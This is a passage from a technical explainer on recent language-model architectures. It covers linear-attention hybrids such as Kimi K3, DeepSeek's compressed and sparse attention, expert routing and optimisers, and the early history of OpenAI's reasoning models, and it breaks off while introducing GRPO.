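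Mamba-2 uses almost the same layer, but it was developed as a state space model. These models come from control theory, where engineers use a few linear equations to track the hidden condition of a system such as an aircraft. Albert Gu and Tri Dao published the first Mamba in December 2023. In that model, how fast the memory fades and what enters it depend on the current token. Their 2024 follow-up, Mamba-2, reduced the fading to a single factor per head, which makes the layer a form of linear attention with a forget gate.

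All five layers can train in parallel because their factors, keys and values depend only on the layer's input, whereas an LSTM's gates also depend on its memory. A program can therefore combine the updates of several tokens into a few matrix products ahead of time. FlashKDA, Moonshot's code for KDA, handles 16 tokens at once, which cuts a chain of a million steps to 62,500. Graphics processors also run matrix products faster than single-token updates, which can use only their general-purpose units. By codepointer's figures, an Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second when it multiplies matrices by matrices, against 67 trillion on its general-purpose units.

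### What a fixed memory forgets

Researchers had measured the recall problem before either Chinese lab committed to linear attention. In *Zoology* (2023), Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 17 language models, some with attention and some with gated convolutions, a popular alternative at the time that needs less compute. The attention models predicted text better, and 82% of the difference came from tokens that a model could get right by recalling earlier text. On a pure recall task, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a gated-convolution model with 1.4 billion.

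*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) adds a proof that a model with a fixed-size memory cannot copy every long text. A memory of *b* bits can be in at most 2ᵇ different states. When there are more possible texts than states, at least two texts must leave the memory in the same state, and the model cannot copy both. A small transformer, which keeps every token, has no such limit at practical lengths. The paper also tests trained models by giving them a phone book and asking for one person's number. A transformer with 410 million parameters outperformed a Mamba model with 2.8 billion once the book had about 70 entries.

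The proof matters less for today's models than the phone-book test does. Kimi K3's linear layers together hold about 109 million numbers in memory. At 16 bits each, those could in principle record about 100 million tokens, far more than the one million the model accepts. But each layer can read its memory only by multiplying it with a query, which mixes overlapping entries, and it must select what to keep before the question arrives.

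If exact lookup is the main weakness, a few full-attention layers might fix it. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), training models with 8 billion parameters on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. Pure Mamba models matched or beat the transformer on many tasks but trailed on the phone book test and on tasks that required learning from examples in the prompt. A hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers and 4 attention layers, alongside the usual feed-forward layers, beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by an average of 2.65 points. This was the strongest controlled evidence for hybrids at the time, although 8 billion parameters was already small for a commercial model.

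### MiniMax adopts a hybrid and gives it up

MiniMax released MiniMax-01 in January 2025. The model has 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active for each token. Seven of every eight layers use lightning attention, a form of linear attention whose memory fades at a fixed rate, and the eighth uses full attention. In June the company released M1, a reasoning model made by training MiniMax-01 further with reinforcement learning. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer, and with full attention each new token has to attend to all the text before it. MiniMax reported that M1 needed about a quarter of the operations of DeepSeek's R1 to generate 100,000 tokens.

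MiniMax's next model, M2, has full attention in every layer. MiniMax explained the change in a post titled *Why Did MiniMax M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* (2025). During MiniMax-01's development, the company's hybrids had looked as good as full attention on the usual benchmarks, such as school-style exams and competition mathematics. At larger scale, the hybrid was clearly worse at reasoning that connects several pieces of information in sequence. The team then devised smaller tests that exposed this weakness and improved the hybrid until it passed them. But the team could not tell whether those tests would still predict a bigger model's performance, or whether other weaknesses remained, and finding out would have taken a lot of computation.

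The post also cited immature software. Many linear-attention layers spent their time moving data instead of computing, even in training. Their memory was sensitive to rounding, so storing it in low precision was risky. Two standard ways to speed up a model in use did not yet work well with them. One is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. The other is prefix caching, in which the server reuses the stored keys and values of text it has already processed, such as earlier messages in a conversation, and processes only the new text.

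These are good reasons for a company to avoid linear attention in a product it had to ship in 2025, but they are weaker evidence about linear attention itself. The post gives no scores for the reasoning deficit. MiniMax had also used an early type of linear attention that lacked the delta rule, along with relatively few full-attention layers. Moonshot's experiments suggest that the type matters a lot. Moonshot trained small networks to reverse a sequence, recall the value for one of many keys, and track the contents of a stack. codepointer reports that Mamba-2, whose memory fades but which also lacks the delta rule, scored zero on all three tasks at a length of 1,024 tokens. KDA did at least as well as Gated DeltaNet at every length up to 2,048, and it learned the reversal and recall tasks in about a third of the training steps.

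### Moonshot's test model

Moonshot's July 2025 flagship, K2, still had full attention in every layer, using the compressed form that DeepSeek had introduced, multi-head latent attention (*Kimi K2*, 2025). Moonshot first tried KDA on a much smaller model. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes this model, which has 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and one layer of compressed full attention for every three KDA layers. The hybrid scored higher on every task evaluated than a version trained with the same recipe but with full attention throughout.

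*Kimi Linear* reports that on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, the full-attention model scored 47.2, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet 47.9 and the KDA hybrid 51.0. The inputs were no longer than about 4,000 tokens, so the KDA hybrid's advantage has nothing to do with long texts. Moonshot AI's page for the model, *Kimi Linear 48B A3B Base*, reports that on RULER, a set of retrieval tasks, the KDA hybrid scored 84.3 with inputs of 128,000 tokens and ran almost four times as fast as full attention. At a million tokens, it produced each token 6.3 times as fast. Its cache is 75% smaller, which accounts for a factor of four at most. The rest of the speedup presumably comes from using the freed memory to serve more users at once.

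The hybrid's advantage on short inputs is surprising, because a full-attention layer has access to everything a linear layer has processed. NVIDIA's hybrid also beat its transformer, so the result is not specific to one lab's setup. A plausible reason is that older inputs fade from a linear layer's memory, which gives it built-in information about order and recency that full attention has to get in other ways. Kimi Linear has no rotary position embeddings and relies on its KDA layers to track word order.

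Moonshot had invented the method it was testing, and the model was small. A year later, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), the report on an 80-billion-parameter model, provided some outside support. It reports that replacing Gated DeltaNet, KDA's predecessor, with KDA in trial models of 5 to 15 billion parameters lowered the loss by about 0.02 and raised the MMLU-Pro score by 5 points, compared with 3.1 points in Moonshot's comparison. This confirms that KDA improves on Gated DeltaNet, but it is not a test against full attention. A model with 3 billion active parameters is also too small to test MiniMax's objection that the weakness appears only at scale.

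### Kimi K3

K3 scaled the design to almost 60 times the size of Kimi Linear. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion active, in 93 layers. KDA is used in 69 of the layers, and compressed full attention with an output gate in the other 24. Every fourth layer has full attention, as does the last, so that the final step before the model predicts a token can draw on the whole text. The feed-forward part has 896 experts, and the router picks 16 of them for each token.

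K3 also changes the residual connection. In an ordinary transformer, layer 90 receives the sum of everything the earlier layers have added and cannot single out layer 5's contribution. Attention residuals replace this plain sum with a weighted one. Each layer compares a learned query with the outputs of earlier parts of the network and draws most on those that match best. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, by genaiassembling, explains that comparing all 93 layers with each other would require too much communication between chips, so Moonshot groups them into seven blocks of 12 and one of 9. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* puts the overhead at about 4% in training and 2% in use, and describes the improvement as small but consistent.

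#### The effect on the cache

In the 80-layer example from the first section, a million tokens needed a KV cache of 328 GB. Replacing three quarters of the layers with linear attention leaves 20 layers that store keys and values, so the cache shrinks to 82 GB. If the other 60 layers have 64 heads each, with a memory of 128 × 128 numbers per head, they add 0.13 GB regardless of the number of tokens. The table shows the same calculation for K3, based on codepointer's count of 1,152 bytes per token for each compressed full-attention layer.

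| Design | Cache for one million tokens | Fixed memory |
|---|---|---|
| 80-layer example, all full attention | 328 GB | None |
| The same with 60 linear layers | 82 GB | 0.13 GB |
| K3 with full attention in all 93 layers | 107 GB | None |
| K3 as released | 28 GB | 0.23 GB |

The hybrid therefore cuts memory by a factor of just under four. Compression saves much more, since storing separate keys and values for each of K3's 96 heads would take about 43 times as much space in every full-attention layer. Gemma 3's window layers would also save more than the hybrid, leaving 55 GB in the 80-layer example, but they cannot attend to anything further back than their window, while a linear layer keeps at least an imprecise record of the entire text. For texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, K3's hybrid takes more memory than full attention would, because its fixed memory has its full size from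 the first token.

Prefix caching, one of MiniMax's objections, uses up part of the memory saving. A server can cut off a KV cache at any token, but a linear layer keeps only the latest state of its memory. To return to an earlier point in a conversation, the server needs a copy of the memory as it was then. Saving a copy after every token would take over 200 terabytes for a million tokens. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, singled out this problem in *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). Their solution, to which Moonshot contributed, saves a copy every 32,000 tokens and at the end of each prompt, according to Chen and colleagues. Over a million tokens, the regular copies add about 7 GB to the 28 GB.

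This matters because programming agents resend long histories. Chen and colleagues replayed recorded sessions with a median of 65 turns, in which the model read 142,000 tokens per turn and wrote only 444. On one server with Nvidia's B300 chips, K3's weights left room to cache 3.25 million tokens. With more than eight sessions at once, the server began to discard cached text that was soon needed again, and less than 10% of the repeated text was in the cache when it could have been 95%. So memory still limits how many people one server can handle, even with linear attention in three quarters of the layers. But K3 came with working prefix caching and a draft model for speculative decoding, so two of the gaps MiniMax described in 2025 were much smaller nine months later.

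#### How good K3 is

Moonshot AI acknowledged in its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 was weaker overall than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The testing firm Artificial Analysis also found this, scoring K3 at 57.1 on its index, Claude Fable 5 at 59.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 58.9. The next-highest-scoring open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored 51.1. The table shows four results from Moonshot AI's model card.

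| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning over long documents (AA-LCR) | 74.7 | 70.0 | 73.7 | 71.3 |
| Long programming projects (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Research-level physics (CritPt) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |
| Expert questions, no tools (HLE) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | – |

K3 gets some of its best results on long inputs, where it should do worst if linear attention lost important details. Claude Fable 5's programming score may be too low for a fair comparison, because the model switched to a fallback on 35% of the tasks. K3 is furthest behind on difficult physics and expert knowledge. That could be the reasoning deficit that MiniMax described, but Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which uses sparse attention instead of linear attention, scores even lower on the physics test. Differences in data and reinforcement learning could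 explain the gap just as well. To find out whether linear attention is the cause, K3 would have to be compared with a version that uses full attention in every layer, which Moonshot has not published.

By October Moonshot AI had a newer model, K3.1 Pro, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as K3 with much more reinforcement learning. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, compared with 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. A model with linear attention in most of its layers can therefore compete with the strongest closed models, at least on this kind of task.

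#### The claimed efficiency gain

Moonshot says that K3 has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, meaning that K2's methods would need about 2.5 times as much training computation to produce an equally good model. The technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes the gain to the combination of KDA (the model's linear attention), attention residuals, the new mixture of experts, and better training and data recipes. Its summary does not separate their contributions.

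The factor of 2.5 can be roughly divided. Chen and colleagues give a factor of 1.25 for attention residuals, which leaves a factor of 2 for everything else. The Dwarkesh Podcast's article on pretraining found that better data had made training 12 times as efficient over six years, or about 1.5 times per year. If Moonshot's data improved at that pace in the year between K2 and K3, KDA, the new experts and the changes in training would share a remaining factor of about 1.3. The true split may be quite different, because the data figure comes from small models and other labs' datasets. But linear attention probably contributed only a small part of the 2.5. Its main benefit is that it handles long inputs with less computation, which a measure of training efficiency mostly leaves out.

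### How far hybrids have spread

Alibaba's Qwen team, one of the largest publishers of open-weight models, moved to hybrids before Moonshot did. Qwen3-Next, from September 2025, has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion active, and uses Gated DeltaNet in three of every four layers. Qwen kept this pattern in Qwen3.5, whose largest open version at its launch in February 2026 had 397 billion parameters. NVIDIA followed its own 8-billion-parameter study with the Nemotron 3 family. Its smallest model, Nemotron 3 Nano, combines 23 Mamba-2 layers with 6 attention layers. AliceAI uses Moonshot's KDA in the same three-to-one ratio, and Raschka lists KDA among the components of Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash.

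In the quarter of K3's release, 29% of the models added to the catalogue hfviewer had linear-attention layers, up from almost none a year earlier. The catalogue counts a hobbyist's model the same as a flagship, so the figure is little evidence of how many people use such models, but it shows that the design has spread beyond a few labs. Qwen, NVIDIA and Moonshot also chose different linear layers and different proportions, so they did not all copy one successful model.

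DeepSeek instead kept attention in every layer but restricted which tokens each layer reads. Moonshot has since combined both ideas. According to Chen and colleagues, Moonshot researcher Jianlin Su said at K3's release that the team kept full attention in the remaining quarter of the layers because it had not found anything better and did not want to change too many parts of the architecture at once. K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November 2026, replaces full attention in those 24 layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. Raschka explains that a learned index now picks at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each query. For a million-token input, that is about 0.2% of the text.

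### Whether K3 is still a transformer

K3 is not a transformer in the narrow sense, which requires full attention in every layer. About 74% of its token-mixing layers are recurrent networks, which work more like an LSTM than like the attention in the original 2017 transformer. K3.1 Pro is even further from the narrow definition, because none of its layers lets a token draw on all earlier tokens at once. Both models are transformers in the broad sense, because they are stacks of the familiar two-part layers and some of those layers use attention.

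The leading labs agree on the transformer only in the broad sense of the term, so they agree on less than the shared name suggests. They all use feed-forward networks, some form of residual connection and at least a minority of layers that can look up individual tokens. They no longer agree on how most layers should pass information between tokens, which is what originally distinguished the transformer from recurrent networks. Purely recurrent models are still absent from the top of the rankings, and the phone-book experiments offer a good reason why. MiniMax and Moonshot reached opposite decisions in the same month about whether to keep full attention in the remaining layers. They had tested different versions of linear attention at different scales, and both could defend their choice with their own experiments.

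## DeepSeek: redesigning the transformer for scarce hardware

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, has kept attention in every layer of its models but changed how much each layer stores and reads. The obvious explanation is a shortage of chips. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 with slower links between chips, but a year later the restrictions covered the H800 too. DeepSeek trained V3, the main model it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) report in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that the company's network could have connected 16,384 chips, and they attribute the smaller number to "policy and regulatory constraints."

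### Compressing keys and values

Each V3 layer has 128 attention heads, and each head uses a key and a value of 128 entries. Storing them all would take 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. Where grouped-query attention makes heads share keys and values, DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention gives each head its own but stores only a compressed version. DeepSeek introduced it with V2 in May 2024, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) sets out the steps:

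c = Dh

kᵢ = Uᵢc

vᵢ = Vᵢc

Here h is the token's vector, with 7,168 entries. The matrix D compresses it into c, which has 512, and the layer stores c in the cache. To get the token's key and value, head i multiplies the cached c by its own matrices Uᵢ and Vᵢ. DeepSeek trains all these matrices together, so training determines what the 512 numbers preserve.

When the model generates text, the layer can skip the expansion. The match between a query q and a key is q·(Uᵢc), which equals (Uᵢᵀq)·c, so the layer can transform each head's query once and compare it directly with the stored vectors. A similar step avoids expanding the values.

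Rotary positions would break this shortcut, because the matrix between q and c would then differ for every distance between tokens. DeepSeek therefore leaves the compressed part unrotated and stores the position in a separate 64-entry key shared by all heads. Together, the two parts contain 576 numbers per token and layer. With 61 layers and 2 bytes per number, one token needs 576 × 61 × 2 = 70,272 bytes, or about 70 KB. The standard 80-layer example needs 0.33 MB, 4.7 times as much, and V3 with separate keys and values for every head would need 4 MB.

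Using the compressed keys and values directly requires more arithmetic. For each earlier token, a head multiplies 576 pairs of numbers to measure the match and 512 to average the values, or 1,088 in total, compared with 320 if the keys and values were expanded. The extra arithmetic is usually worthwhile because a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for data from memory.

Compression did better than sharing keys and values in DeepSeek's ablations for V2, which are experiments that change one part of a model and keep the rest. The V3 report describes its performance as comparable to that of separate keys and values. This is plausible because a layer computes all 32,768 numbers in the keys and values from the same 7,168 numbers, so they were never independent.

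### Many small experts

DeepSeek also uses unusually small experts. V3's router picks eight of 256 for each token, which allows about 410 trillion combinations. If the model instead had 32 experts, each eight times as large, and used one per token, it would have the same number of total and active parameters but only 32 options for each token. Another expert processes every token, so the others do not all have to learn the same common patterns.

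The experts run on different chips, so when one expert is overloaded, the other chips have to wait. Developers usually prevent this with an auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that they add to the training objective. A strong penalty makes the model worse because it pushes tokens towards experts that suit them less.

DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top eight. After every training step, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and rises by 0.001 if it received too few. Suppose an overused expert scoring 0.62 for some token competes for the last place with an underused one scoring 0.60. The gap closes by 0.002 per step, so the underused expert wins after 11 steps. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, and the layer still weights each expert's output by its original score.

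DeepSeek tested this on a model with 229 billion parameters, about the size of V2. Replacing the auxiliary loss with biases raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 70.7 to 74.5. The score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 40.2 to 46.3, a difference of only 10 of its 164 tasks. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.3 to 67.2.

The gain may come less from the bias method itself than from letting a single text use the experts unevenly, which lets them specialise. In a smaller experiment with 1-billion-parameter models, the biases gave a loss of 2.253, as did an auxiliary loss that balanced the experts over a whole batch of texts. An auxiliary loss that balanced them within each text gave 2.258. V3 still uses a very weak auxiliary loss to prevent extreme imbalance within one text.

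The hardware shaped the routing more directly. In DeepSeek's cluster, chips in the same server exchange data about four times as fast as chips in different servers. V3 spreads its experts over eight servers, and the router can send each token to experts on at most four of them. Each chosen server receives the token once and passes it on internally. By a rough count, this rule leaves 70 trillion of the 410 trillion possible combinations of experts.

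Sparse experts reduced the computation needed to train V3. Zhao and colleagues report that training took 250 billion operations per token, against 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which V3 beat on most tests. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones, and measured a relative accuracy loss below 0.25% in trials. The final training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per hour. That widely quoted figure excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments.

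### Sparse attention in V3.2

Compression shrinks each token's entry in the cache, but the attention layer still reads every entry. In February 2025 DeepSeek published *Native Sparse Attention*, which describes a method in which the layer instead reads summaries of the text and a selection of individual tokens. Models trained with this method from the start matched or beat models with full attention.

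DeepSeek put a simpler version into an experimental model that September and into V3.2 in December. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how a small extra network, the indexer, scores each earlier token s for the current token t:

Iₜₛ = Σⱼ wₜⱼ ReLU(qₜⱼ · kₛ)

The indexer has its own short queries q and keys k and only a few heads j, whose weights w depend on the current token. ReLU sets negative matches to zero. The layer then applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. At V3.2's maximum length of 128,000 tokens, that is about 1.6% of the text. The indexer still compares every token with all earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the length, but each comparison takes little computation. The cache doesn't shrink, because the indexer may select any of the tokens for a later query.

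DeepSeek adapted the previous version, V3.1-Terminus, for this instead of training a new model. It first froze everything except the indexer, which it trained on 2.1 billion tokens to predict where full attention put its weight. Then it switched to sparse attention and trained the whole model on 944 billion more tokens, about 6% as many as in V3's pretraining.

DeepSeek gave the old model and the new sparse model the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so the comparison between them is fairly well controlled. The two models performed about equally on standard tests and received similar scores from users' votes in blind comparisons. The sparse model scored four points higher on the long-document test AA-LCR. It also had some extra training, which may have hidden a small drop in performance, but there is no sign of a large one.

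### V4 compresses the text itself

V4, released in April 2026, accepts a million tokens. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two kinds of attention, which alternate through the model's 61 layers.

Compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one cache entry, using learned weights. Each entry also draws on the previous 4 tokens, so neighbouring entries overlap. An indexer then picks 1,024 entries for each query. Heavily compressed attention merges 128 tokens, roughly a paragraph, into one entry and reads all the entries. At a million tokens, a compressed sparse layer reads 1,024 of 250,000 entries, and a heavily compressed layer reads about 7,800. Every layer also reads the last 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words matter most and the newest block may still be incomplete.

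In the cache, 30 layers hold 250,000 entries each and 31 hold 7,800 each, for a total of about 7.7 million. Each entry takes 576 bytes, because DeepSeek stores most of its 512 numbers in 8 bits each. The entries take about 4.5 GB, and the indexer's keys bring the estimated total to about 5 GB.

| Design | Cache for one million tokens |
|---|---|
| Standard 80-layer example | 328 GB |
| V3's design, extended to this length | 70 GB |
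| Kimi K3 | 28 GB |
| V4-Pro | About 5 GB |

The first three rows assume 16-bit numbers, which accounts for a factor of nearly two of the difference. Even so, V4 saves more memory than K3 does with linear attention in three quarters of its layers. DeepSeek has since worked on compressing the cache further, in a paper on V4.1-Flash that the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) cites.

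As with linear attention, reusing old conversations is harder than with an ordinary cache. Saving the uncompressed recent tokens for every point in a text would take about eight times as much space as the compressed entries. Instead, DeepSeek can leave them out and recompute the last 128 × 61 = 7,808 tokens when a user returns.

#### What the efficiency figures mean

DeepSeek estimates that with a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations V3.2 needs to generate a token, and 10% of the cache. For V4-Flash, a smaller version with 13 billion active parameters, the estimates are 10% and 7%. These reductions depend on context length. V4-Pro has a third more active parameters than V3.2, so it should need more computation per token on short texts, where attention requires little computation.

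These figures also don't show how well the model uses a million tokens. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a test in which the model must find one of eight similar passages in a long conversation. V4-Pro scores above 0.82 up to 256,000 tokens but only 0.59 at a million. On DeepSeek's two tests with million-token inputs, V4-Pro beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (83.5 to 76.3 and 62.0 to 53.8) but lost to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 92.9 and 71.7. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was about three to six months behind the best closed models in reasoning.

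V4 is clearly better than V3.2 overall. Before fine-tuning, V4-Pro scored 51.5 on a long-document test and V3.2 scored 40.2. But V4-Pro is larger, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, more than twice V3's 14.8 trillion. DeepSeek has not published a comparison with a version of V4 that uses full attention, so the effect of compression on quality is unknown.

### Steadier residual connections and a new optimiser

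V4 also changes the residual connection. Hyper-connections, a method from researchers at ByteDance, replace the single running vector for each token with several parallel ones. DeepSeek uses four. Before each block, the model combines these vectors into one input. After the block, it mixes the four with a learned 4 × 4 matrix and adds the block's output to each in a learned proportion. This lets the model carry more information between layers without making the blocks larger.

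But the mixing matrices multiply from layer to layer, so even small amplifications compound. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that the matrices amplified signals up to 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model, and that training became unstable. Growth of only 14% per block comes to roughly 3,000-fold after 60 blocks.

DeepSeek's solution allows only matrices with no negative entries, whose rows and columns each add up to 1. Each new vector is then a weighted average of the old ones. For example, if the first entries of two vectors are 10 and 2, mixing the vectors in proportions of 3 to 1 and 1 to 3 gives 8 and 4. The total stays at 12, and neither entry can exceed the old maximum. Multiplying two such matrices gives another of the same kind, so these limits hold across any number of layers. The model produces the matrices by rescaling the rows and columns in turn, 20 times.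 This makes the sums only approximately 1, and the largest amplification was 1.6.

| 27-billion-parameter model | Reasoning (BBH) | Broad exam (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary residual connection | 43.8 | 59.0 |
| Hyper-connections | 48.9 | 63.0 |
| Constrained hyper-connections | 51.0 | 63.4 |

Most of the gain comes from the extra vectors, while the constraint makes the method safe to scale. The method adds 6.7% to training time. Xie and colleagues found that its advantage shrank slightly as models grew from 3 to 27 billion parameters, and V4-Pro is almost 60 times as large as their biggest test model. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) argues that the constraint also limits what the mixing can express, and proposes a different one.

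The optimiser is the rule that turns the training signal into changes to the parameters. For most of its matrices, V4 uses Muon, which Moonshot had already scaled up to large language models. Any matrix stretches some directions more than others, by factors called singular values. In a typical update, a few directions dominate. Muon brings all the singular values close to 1, so that the weaker directions also count. It does this by repeated matrix multiplication, which changes each singular value σ by a formula such as

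σ → 2σ − 1.5σ³ + 0.5σ⁵

A value of 0.8 becomes 0.996 in one step. DeepSeek chose Muon because it learns faster and more stably than the previous optimiser.

V4's training was less smooth than V3's, which never had to be restarted from an earlier point. The loss repeatedly jumped, and DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers. Limiting the values inside the experts worked, as did running the router on slightly older parameters when trouble started. DeepSeek acknowledges that it does not fully understand why these remedies work. It also says that keeping many tested parts to reduce risk made the architecture relatively complex, and it plans to simplify the design.

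### How other labs took up the design

DeepSeek publishes its weights and detailed reports, so other labs can copy its parts quickly.

| Part | First DeepSeek model | Later model | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3's compressed attention and small experts | V3, December 2024 | Kimi K2 (Moonshot), July 2025 | 7 months |
| The same | V3, December 2024 | Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | 12 months |
| Sparse attention | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | GLM-5 (Zhipu, also called Z.ai), February 2026 | 5 months |
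| The same | V3.2-Exp, September 2025 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot), November 2026 | 14 months |

Mistral made the fewest changes. According to Raschka, its model uses DeepSeek V3's architecture with half as many experts, each twice as large. Zhipu modified the sparse attention it took from DeepSeek. *Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) notes that every four sparse-attention layers in GLM-5.2 share one indexer, which saves most of the indexer's work.

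DeepSeek borrows others' ideas just as readily. Besides Muon and hyper-connections, V4 uses two small stabilising techniques that DeepSeek credits to OpenAI's gpt-oss. DeepSeek also trained V3 to predict two tokens at once, an idea from researchers at Meta. The second prediction is correct 80 to 90% of the time, which lets V3 generate text about 1.8 times as fast. The open-weight labs resemble one another partly because they read the same papers, so when several of them use the same component, they have not necessarily each tested it independently.

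### How much the shortage explains

The shortage limited how much DeepSeek could train. The company acknowledged that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it had used less training computation. Zhao and colleagues also describe testing each technique on small models, tuning it briefly on larger ones and then committing to a single full run, because thorough tests at full size were too expensive. Small experts and 8-bit training get more out of a fixed number of chips, so they fit the explanation well.

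The H800's specific weakness explains much less. Nvidia had cut the speed of links within a server from 900 to 400 GB per second, but not the chip's memory or its ordinary AI arithmetic. DeepSeek responded mainly in its training software, for example by no longer splitting single matrices across chips. The four-server rule is the clearest case of hardware shaping the model, but it reduces traffic between servers, which is slow on H100s too, so a lab with H100s would have had the same reason to adopt it. DeepSeek dropped the rule in V4 after changing how it divides work among its chips.

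Compressed and sparse attention would be useful with any number of chips, because they mainly reduce the cost of serving long texts, which every lab pays for each user. OpenAI and Google have far more hardware, yet they limit attention to short windows in many layers of their open-weight models for much the same reason. Mistral is not subject to the export controls and still chose DeepSeek's design. Constrained hyper-connections and Muon improve learning, so a richer lab would benefit from them too.

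Labs responded to the chip shortage in different ways. MiniMax and Moonshot faced the same export controls as DeepSeek, but MiniMax returned to full attention and Moonshot turned to linear attention. A lab with plenty of chips could have kept grouped-query attention and used 4.7 times as much cache, so scarcity probably led DeepSeek to look for memory savings earlier and accept a more complicated model to get them.

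## OpenAI: reasoning models, and how fast rivals followed

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long series of intermediate steps before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems in AIME, a competition for the best high-school mathematicians in the United States, while the company's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12%. OpenAI credited a new kind of training and did not mention a new architecture. The research behind o1 had taken years, yet DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later and published both the weights and the method.

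### From Q* to o1

In Sequoia Capital's interview *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*, Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, dates the start of serious work on reasoning to 2021. Language models at that time began their answers immediately. McGrew compares this to multiplying two five-digit numbers without a scratch pad, which hardly anyone can do. Because people mostly publish their conclusions and not the thoughts that led to them, models could not easily learn the missing steps from pretraining and would have to find useful ones themselves.

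A discouraging forecast gave OpenAI another reason to develop reasoning models. Łukasz Kaiser (2025), in *Learning Powerful Models*, recalls that the company's models between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 solved about 35% of GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Extending the trend suggested that a model would need hundreds of trillions of parameters to reach 60%, and the internet doesn't contain enough text to train one that large. The forecast was too pessimistic. GPT-4 passed 90% in 2023, though with a prompt that contained worked solutions, which led it to write out its own steps.

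Google had published some of the groundwork. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) cover chain-of-thought prompting, a 2022 technique that encourages a model to write intermediate steps, and Minerva, a Google model. Minerva's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 33.6% to 50.3% when it solved each problem many times and gave its most common answer, but the gain levelled off before 100 attempts. In 2023 OpenAI trained a second model to score each step of a solution. Using that model to choose among many GPT-4 solutions gave 78.2% on MATH, according to *Test-time compute*, an online history of these methods.

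These systems all needed extra machinery around the language model. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Hunter Lightman, who worked on the step-scoring system, says he changed his mind after seeing the results of a single model trained with reinforcement learning. It scored higher on mathematics than any of the special-purpose systems the team had built. Its written steps also looked different, because when it got stuck, it noted the mistake, went back and tried another approach. Lightman's colleague Noam Brown, known for his poker programs, had discussed with others how to build in this ability, then saw it appear once the model could write longer chains of steps.

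Brown also says that much of the earlier research failed and that OpenAI's leaders kept funding it anyway. So the company invested for years before it had decisive evidence. At the start, it had little more to go on than game-playing programs, which improved a lot when they had more time per move.

Outsiders first heard of the project in November 2023, when press reports called it Q*. The reports credited Ilya Sutskever with the underlying idea and Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor with building the model. The later code name was Strawberry, and Lightman's only explanation is that someone was eating a box of strawberries when the team needed a name. Jerry Tworek, who ran the reasoning team and has since left, was also in the core group behind o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*. OpenAI has never published o1's training algorithm, so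 the best description of how such training works comes from DeepSeek.

### How the training works

Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem by writing a chain of thought and then a final answer. A program checks the answer by comparing it with the known correct answer or by running the model's code on test cases. Training then makes chains that led to correct answers more likely and the others less likely. Nobody has to judge the individual steps or write out solutions for the model to imitate.

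DeepSeek's algorithm, set out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group by calculating an advantage:

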